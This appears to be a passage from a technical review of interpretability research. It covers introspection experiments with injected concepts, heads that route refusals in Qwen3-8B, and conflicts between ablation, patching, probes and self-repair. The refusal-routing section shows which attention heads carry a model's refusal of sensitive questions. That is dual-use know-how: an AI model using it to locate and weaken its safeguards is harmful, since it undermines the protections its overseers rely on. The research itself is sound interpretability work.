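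The depth of the injection also differs. Macar and colleagues injected at layer 37 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B, about 60% of the way through the model. The gate heads in Gemma 3 12B are in layers 21 to 28 of 48, or 44–58% of the way through. If Gemma 3 27B has similar heads at a similar relative depth, they ran before the injection and couldn't have responded to it.

The results may also differ because Macar and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time, which can hide a joint effect, while Zou and colleagues changed heads in four to eight layers at once. The models differ too, but this is a less likely explanation because the gate and router heads appeared in three model families.

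Gemma-3-12B would be a good model for settling this, because its gate heads are known and transcoders for it have been published. Researchers could keep the question and the injection layer fixed, inject the concept either at an earlier word or at the last token, and reset the 32 gate heads in both cases. If the first explanation is right, the reset should suppress reports of the earlier injection much more than reports of the injection at the last token. They could then look for MLP features that promote "none" and test whether the gate heads act through them. If giving the gate heads their injected outputs lowers these features, and holding the features high blocks the reports, the two studies have found successive parts of one circuit. If reports continue with the features held high, the heads also affect the answer in some other way.

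### A detector produced by training

A third study, *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025), suggests that attention heads can matter collectively even when no small group of them does. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report injected vectors and name the concept, training on 500 concepts and testing on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 7.9% of injections before fine-tuning and 95.5% after. It named the concept in 71.2% of trials and gave no false alarms on uninjected prompts. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%.

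Detecting the injection didn't help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa used steering vectors to push five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the trained versions gave the wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals.

They then studied the mechanism in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, they subtracted the uninjected residual stream from the injected one at every layer after the injection. They defined the detection direction as the average of these differences over the training concepts at the last layer. At layer 28, where the concepts were injected, the differences for new concepts had a cosine of about 0.2 with this direction. The cosine rose steadily to about 0.75 by layer 41. Different vectors thus rotate towards one shared direction over 13 layers.

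Some of this convergence would happen in any detector. The trained model begins its answer in nearly the same way whatever the concept, so its final states should become similar as the answer approaches. A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the rotation matters. The researchers fitted a linear map, plus a constant, that predicts the layer-41 difference from the original vector, and added its prediction directly at layer 41. The probability of reporting an injection was 0.503, compared with 0.502 for a normal injection and 0.348 with none. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave 0.326. The layers in between are therefore needed to turn the original vector into a signal that can produce the report.

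Predicting the same constant difference for every concept gave a cosine of only 0.31 with the true differences. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because the constant should point in roughly the detection direction and so reach a cosine of about 0.75.

Ablating the five most important heads in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. But when Rivera and Africa froze the output of all the attention layers after the injection, the probability of a report fell close to its uninjected level for the three concepts they tried. They injected at the last token of the prompt, so attention contributed even though it didn't have to carry the signal there from an earlier token. This suggests that injection position doesn't fully explain why the other two studies conflict, and that single-layer ablations miss a joint effect across layers.

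The result looks more like gradual accumulation than a handover between two stages. But the model is unusual, because fine-tuning had cut Gemma's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. A mechanism installed by fine-tuning may also differ from one a model already has.

### A general push towards "Yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "Yes" to any question. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by applying the same injections before two kinds of question. One kind asked whether the model had detected an injected thought, and the other asked something with an obvious answer of "No", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

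Injection moved the logit difference between "YES" and "NO" by almost the same amount for the detection question and the control questions. With the strongest injection at layer 0, the difference rose by 3.19 for the detection question and 3.22 for the control questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the apparent detection in this model comes entirely from a general shift in the output.

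The model had hardly been detecting injected concepts in the ordinary sense. The logit difference was −3.96 without an injection, so a rise of 3.19 still leaves "NO" ahead on average. The researchers report 97.3% accuracy for this condition only because they measured each answer relative to that baseline.

The most serious objection to a two-stage hypothesis is that an injected vector may simply push the output towards "Yes", in which case no component has to gather or combine evidence of an injection. Ablating some heads or features could still lower the detection rate, but those heads or features would be part of a mechanism for answering "Yes".

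The objection applies less well to larger models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in up to 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. On 20 control questions, injections rarely turned a "No" into a "Yes". The main exception was Qwen's answer to whether it had a special interest in fruits, which became "Yes" in 22.7% of trials.

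Qwen showed a narrower bias when the control question resembled the detection prompt. When a concept was injected at layer 30 at the highest strength, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At many layers, it reported an injection into another model as often as an injection into itself. At the layers where Lederman and Mahowald consider the effect genuine, it reported injections into itself more often than it made any of these false claims. A fair estimate of detection should still subtract the rate of false claims on closely matched questions.

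Asking the model to locate the injection avoids most of the problem, because a push towards "Yes" can't favour the right sentence. Even Llama-3.1-8B could pick which of ten sentences contained an injection, with up to 88% accuracy for injections at layer 2. It could also identify which of two sentences had the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. It lost both abilities when the injection came in later layers. Hahami and colleagues found that attention to the injected sentence increased immediately after the injection, while the logit lens showed the right answer emerging only gradually, between layers 4 and 20. They suggest that heads first route the signal to the last token and that later layers turn it into an answer. This resembles a two-stage account with a slow second stage, but they didn't ablate the heads to test it.

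The objection applies more strongly to the gate heads of Zou and colleagues than to the router heads. The gate heads shift the balance between "none" and all ten labels, and a general bias against negative answers would do the same. As with Gemma's gate features, researchers could test this by asking an unrelated question, such as which of ten listed words is a colour when none is.

### Injection or anomaly?

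A model could also detect that something is unusual without detecting that anyone has changed its activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that an experiment can't distinguish these two abilities if every trial is either normal or injected. They added a third kind of trial, in which nothing is injected but the prompt is unusual because it tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

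Like Claude, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection in injected trials and rarely did in normal ones. But they also reported injections in many trials with the strange prompt. When Singh and colleagues let the models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "neither". Gemma-3-27B also passed the two-way test but failed the three-way one.

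Some evidence counts against a completely general anomaly detector. Zou and colleagues injected random directions of the same size as their concept vectors, and the models reported a position no more often than on uninjected prompts (3.4% against 3.3% in Qwen). But the comparison favours the concept vectors, because the researchers had selected the concepts, layer and strength for good performance and made no such selection for the random directions. With the concepts that Qwen located poorly, it found the right position in only 1.7% of trials, not much better than the 0.8% for random directions. The result also doesn't hold for all disturbances and models, since OLMo-3.1-32B could identify which of two sentences had noise in its activations.

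The detector that Rivera and Africa trained is more clearly selective. They computed steering vectors for the same concepts by ten other methods and scaled them all to the same length. Detection was 64% or higher when a vector had a cosine of about 0.7 or more with the kind used in training, and below 10% when the cosine was under 0.3. The detector also rejected random noise 94% of the time, but this result is less informative because the training data included noise as an example of no injection.

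A circuit that collects signs of irregularity and then reports them is still a two-stage detector, so this objection changes only the description of the evidence. If strange prompts activate the same carriers and lower the same gates as injections do, the evidence stage represents something like "this is unusual", and "injected thought" is only the answer that the prompt makes available. Whether strange prompts have these effects would be straightforward to check in Gemma 3 27B.

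Before calling the behaviour introspection in a strong sense, Singh and colleagues would also require the model to have a representation that is about its own processing, not just a state that varies with it. A rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector exceeds a certain length would be accurate, but they wouldn't count it. By this standard, even success on the three-way test would not be enough. Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection can be the first step of introspection, as long as the model doesn't translate the disturbance directly into an answer. They cite the gate heads' ability to block a report when the router heads supply a position. This shows that the answer depends on two signals, which supports a staged structure however "introspection" is defined, but it doesn't show that either signal is about the model's own state.

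### Unusual text and unidentified concepts

The model may instead notice odd text and infer that someone injected a thought. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by replacing the model's "Ok" early in the conversation with an unprompted concept word, such as "Bread". Without an injection, neither model reported one. In Zou and colleagues' task, replacing one of the ten words with the concept word or a random word, without an injection, led the models to name that position in only 1% to 11% of trials. An odd word is a milder anomaly than an instruction to be obsessed with something, so these results don't contradict those of Singh and colleagues. If unusual text were the cause, a two-stage account could still be right, but the circuit would be using evidence from the prompt rather than detecting an internal state.

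Lederman and Mahowald's own objection is that the models detect an injection without identifying the concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came later, on average as many as 43 words in for injections at layer 35. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at later layers. They conclude that continued steering makes the model talk about the concept, and that the model doesn't identify it at the moment of detection.

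This weakens any claim that the model reads its own thoughts, but it fits a two-stage detector like the one proposed for Gemma, in which many concepts feed one signal and a separate route carries the concept's identity. Lederman and Mahowald provide some further support from trials in which the models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the logit lens often showed odds of "Yes" over "No" that were 10 to 1,000 times higher than in uninjected runs, and later layers then reversed this. Injections didn't produce a comparable rise on the control questions.

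Zou and colleagues conclude from their random-direction test that the mechanism responds to what the researchers inject as well as to the injection itself. The two claims are compatible. A gate head can respond strongly to "bread" and weakly to "silk" because of how their vectors line up with its query, and still write the same signal for both, which can't be used to distinguish the two concepts in later components.

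## What to change when patching, ablation and attribution disagree

The studies of injected concepts used different tasks and models, which may explain why they disagree about attention heads. But methods can also disagree on the same model and task. This can mean that the hypothesis is wrong, or only that the methods measure different things.

### Three rankings of the same heads

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the heads that lead Qwen3-8B to refuse politically sensitive questions. Frank paired each sensitive prompt with a harmless one with the same syntax, and measured how much more the model's components pushed towards refusal on the sensitive prompt. Three methods ranked L17.H17 (head 17 in layer 17) very differently among the model's 1,152 heads.

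| Method | What it measures | Top head | Rank of L17.H17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | The head's own push towards refusal | L35.H25 | Below 150th |
| Ablation | The loss of refusal signal when a direction linked to political content is removed from the head's output | L22.H7 (8.8%) | 6th (1.8%) |
| Swap between paired prompts | The change when the head's output comes from the other prompt | L17.H17 | 1st |

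L17.H17 can still be an evidence head despite its low attribution rank, because attribution doesn't measure effects that pass through later components. Immediately after layer 17, the head made the second-largest contribution of any head to the direction that represents political content, but by the end of the model, contributions from later layers were much larger.

The disagreement between ablation and swapping is harder to explain. Ablating L22.H7 removed 8.8% of the refusal signal, but swapping its output removed only 0.8%. One possible reason is that L22.H7 writes a constant component along the political direction on both kinds of prompt, which ablation would remove but a swap would leave in place. If so, the swap is the better test of whether the head carries evidence about the topic.

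Frank calls a head a "gate" if it passes two swap tests. Its output from the harmless prompt must weaken the refusal signal on the sensitive prompt, and its output from the sensitive prompt must strengthen the signal on the harmless one. A head that passes only the first test is an "amplifier". To check that L17.H17 affects the amplifiers, Frank zero-ablated it and found that five of six later heads contributed 5–26% less to the refusal signal. The mean suppression was 10.5%, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths, none of which exceeded 7.7%. This supports a link between the stages, although with only ten controls, a head no different from them would have the largest effect one time in 11.

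#### How necessary is an effect of 1%?

Frank calls L17.H17 causally necessary. The effect is unlikely to be noise (permutation test, $p < 0.001$), but the swap removed only 1.1% of the refusal signal. If refusal were ahead by a logit difference of 3, a 1.1% loss would leave it ahead by 2.97. The reverse swap raised the signal on harmless prompts by 0.3%, which is hardly enough to say that the head starts a refusal.

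The head could still matter more than these figures suggest if other heads carry the same evidence. Four other heads in layer 17 were also among the 11 largest contributors right after that layer, so the obvious next experiment is to swap all five together. A joint effect much larger than the sum of the separate effects would indicate redundancy. If the effects only added up, L17.H17 would be one of many small contributors.

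Frank also argues that single-head ablation becomes unreliable in large models. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the largest ablation effect fell by a factor of 58, while the largest swap effect fell only from 2.4% to 1.3%. In the other three pairs of models, ablation effects fell by factors of 17, 8 and 1.3. But the largest ablation effect in Llama-3.3-70B was about ten times that in Llama-3.2-3B, which is from a different generation.

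In Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, the head that Frank identifies by swapping is in the last layer, so it has no later heads to trigger. These heads may affect the answer, but they can't be gates that feed amplifiers. Frank tested the effect on later heads in only three of the 12 models, so the evidence for a shared two-stage structure is much weaker in the other nine.

### When a perfect probe means nothing

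In Frank's account, the evidence forms in layers 15 and 16, just before L17.H17. A probe separated political prompts from others with 100% accuracy, but probes trained on shuffled labels also reached 100%.

Shuffled labels are easy to fit because activations have so many dimensions. A straight line can split three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, as long as the points don't all lie on one line. In $d$ dimensions, a linear probe can do the same for up to $d+1$ points in general position. Qwen3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, far more than the number of prompts in many probing experiments.

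Testing on new prompts helps, but prompts about the same topic share names and phrases that a probe can learn. Frank therefore trained probes on all but one of the political categories and tested them on the one left out. Probes trained on the real labels kept 91–100% accuracy, while those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance. Frank reaches the same conclusion from nine models in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026).

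For the review sorter, one could train a probe on complaints about food and service and test it on complaints about noise. Success would show that the model represents something that different complaints share, but the model might not use this representation to answer.

### Self-repair

An ablation can have little effect because later components compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues found this in the indirect-object circuit, where backup heads start copying the right name when the main name-mover heads are mean-ablated. They suspected the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

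*The Hydra Effect* showed that self-repair doesn't require dropout, since it occurred in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. The researchers replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In most layers, this lowered the score of the model's preferred answer by less than the layer had directly contributed. Without repair, the score would be expected to fall by at least that much. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

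Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit but resample ablation lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the 0.3 difference as self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

Some self-repair occurs even if no later head or MLP responds. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides what is left by a smaller number, $S'$. If the head's direct contribution changes by $\Delta D$ and nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

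$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D.$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then falls by only 0.31, because rescaling raises the remaining 9.5 by 0.19. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change the size of the stream most. Alternatively, researchers can hold the scaling fixed or use path patching.

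#### Finding the backups

A backup that does nothing until another component fails can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and propose ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main components. Ablating a backup should do more damage the second time.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Zero-ablating the three main name-mover heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all 11 heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This is the same kind of redundancy as in the two-cue review sorter with the lower threshold.

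The method separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the AUC to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backups' response therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage the ablation does.

They also removed the main name movers while holding the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when random heads were held instead, so the eight heads' response accounts for a good part of the repair. The method was less accurate in 12 other tests. Its ranking agreed with the measured repair better than chance in 11 of them, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would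 be perfect.

#### Spare parts or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later "backup" components already respond to the signal before it is removed, rather than switching on after a failure. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict.

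They changed this core signal gradually. At a dose of $\lambda = 1$, a neuron has its normal value, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has its value on the matching statement with the opposite truth value. At $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between them, so it favours neither verdict. The contribution of a later component was close to a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda.$$

If $\gamma$ is negative, the component contributes more to the correct verdict as the core signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. For example, with $c = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -1.5$, it contributes −1.0 in the normal run and +0.5 when the signal is neutral. An ablation that weakens the signal would only reduce the component's opposition to the verdict, but the change would look like compensation for the lost signal.

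Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, whereas a spare part that switched on only below some level would have produced a bend. However, the researchers selected components that clearly promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", and they studied only one kind of judgment, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

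The dose scale also shows that zero ablation can add evidence when the researcher means to remove it. Suppose a neuron in the review sorter has a value of 5 for complaints and 3 for ordinary reviews. The neutral value is 4, which mean ablation would supply if the two groups were the same size. An ordinary review puts the neuron one unit below neutral, but zero ablation puts it four units below, so it supplies very strong evidence that the review is not a complaint.

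The two accounts are more similar than their terms suggest. Gong and colleagues' backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their contribution grew gradually as more name movers were removed. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads from the same circuit and found that seven followed a straight line with a negative slope.

Both kinds of response may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one. As it removed more heads, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied words suppressed them less. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads did not reproduce the backup response. The backup heads may therefore respond through other components, which a test of the direct connections alone would miss.

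A two-stage hypothesis needs a second route from the evidence to the answer if it omits a backup component, and a negative connection if it omits a component that counteracts the others. The negative connection is active in the normal run, so a hypothesis without it is incomplete even for inputs on which nothing has failed. Changing the evidence gradually distinguishes the two cases better than removing it all at once.

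### Different inputs and different circuits

Methods may also seem to disagree because researchers tested them on different inputs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt by finding the signals that cause each head to attend where it does. The circuits clustered by prompt format. In GPT-2 small, the order of the two names mattered most, while in Pythia-160M the circuits depended more on small changes in wording. Heads received different signals in different clusters, so averaging over all the prompts could produce a circuit that describes none of them well.

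Circuits that look different can still compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a single copying task. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and repeated each extraction three times. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found for one frequency group also worked for the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on equally common tokens also produced different circuits, so the search procedure caused some of the variation.

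To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. Ablations had confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six.

The two studies' results are compatible because Makou and colleagues compared connections between whole components and didn't look for differences inside them, whereas Franco and colleagues compared the signals that heads receive. Before splitting a detector into two circuits, a researcher should run the circuit found for each group on the other group. If both circuits work equally well on both groups, there is little reason to split the detector.

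The way researchers score a circuit can hide such differences. Suppose a circuit includes the connection from an evidence head to one decision head, but not its connections to other heads. A strict test keeps only the included connection, while a looser one keeps all of the evidence head's outgoing connections. Makou and colleagues found that the looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The looser test is a poor way to test a two-stage hypothesis, because the hypothesis makes a claim about a particular connection.

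#### What errors reveal

An average over all inputs can also hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's mistakes, as it did for Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in three circuits produced by automatic methods, which under mean ablation matched at least 97% of GPT-2 small's correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. Switching to resample ablation raised the share of errors that Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced from 15.2% to 40.6%, but lowered its agreement on correct answers to 91.2%.

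A circuit can match a model's correct answers more often than its errors partly because wrong answers often win by narrow margins, so any small change may flip them. On one set of science questions, a circuit from Llama-3.1-8B matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. When Zhang and colleagues included only correct answers with similarly narrow margins, the match fell to 46.7%, so the circuit was no worse on errors than on comparable correct answers. On the indirect-object task, however, the gap remained after the same comparison.

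Zhang and colleagues also investigated what the original indirect-object circuit had left out. Restoring omitted heads reproduced 137 more of the model's errors. In 107 of these cases, the circuit switched to the correct name when the researchers replaced the signal from the object word, such as "bone", with one from "snack". The object word has no logical bearing on which name is correct, but it had influenced the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. The errors therefore revealed that the model uses evidence missing from the original hypothesis. They recommend reporting agreement on correct and incorrect answers separately. For a yes-or-no detector, one can also separate misses from false alarms.

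### From result to revision

A researcher should first repeat a conflicting measurement with a different replacement value and with the final scaling held fixed, since either may remove the conflict. If the conflict remains, the table lists a suggested change to the hypothesis and an experiment that could show the change is wrong. The experiment needs new inputs, because a hypothesis revised to fit one set of results will fit them whether or not it is true. A better score doesn't show that the revised hypothesis is true either. For the parenthesis checker, extra swaps raised the loss recovered without correcting the hypothesis.

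| Result | Likely revision | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Removing an evidence component has no effect | Add a redundant source of evidence | Remove it together with other candidates, and check whether the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones |
| A component has high direct attribution but little effect when ablated | Add a backup route or a counterweight | Weaken its signal gradually, then remove it while holding later components at their normal outputs |
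| A component has low direct attribution but a large effect when patched | Move it to the evidence stage | Patch only its connections to the proposed decision components |
| Ablation has a large effect but a swap between paired inputs has a small one | Treat the component as general support, not as evidence | Ablate it while the model answers an unrelated yes-or-no question |
| A probe reads the condition but changing what it reads has no effect | Remove that representation from the circuit, or move it to another layer | Test the probe on a new category, then patch at earlier and later layers |
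| Evidence still changes the answer when the decision stage is held fixed | Add a path around the decision stage | Hold other later components fixed, one group at a time, until the remaining effect disappears |
| The average effect hides two groups of inputs | Split the hypothesis into two circuits | Run each group's circuit on the other group |
| Two circuits have different connections but work equally well on both groups | Merge them and keep the shared connections | Repeat the search within one group to see how much its results vary |
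| The circuit reproduces correct answers but not errors | Add the missing evidence | Restore omitted components on new errors, and compare them with random additions of the same size |
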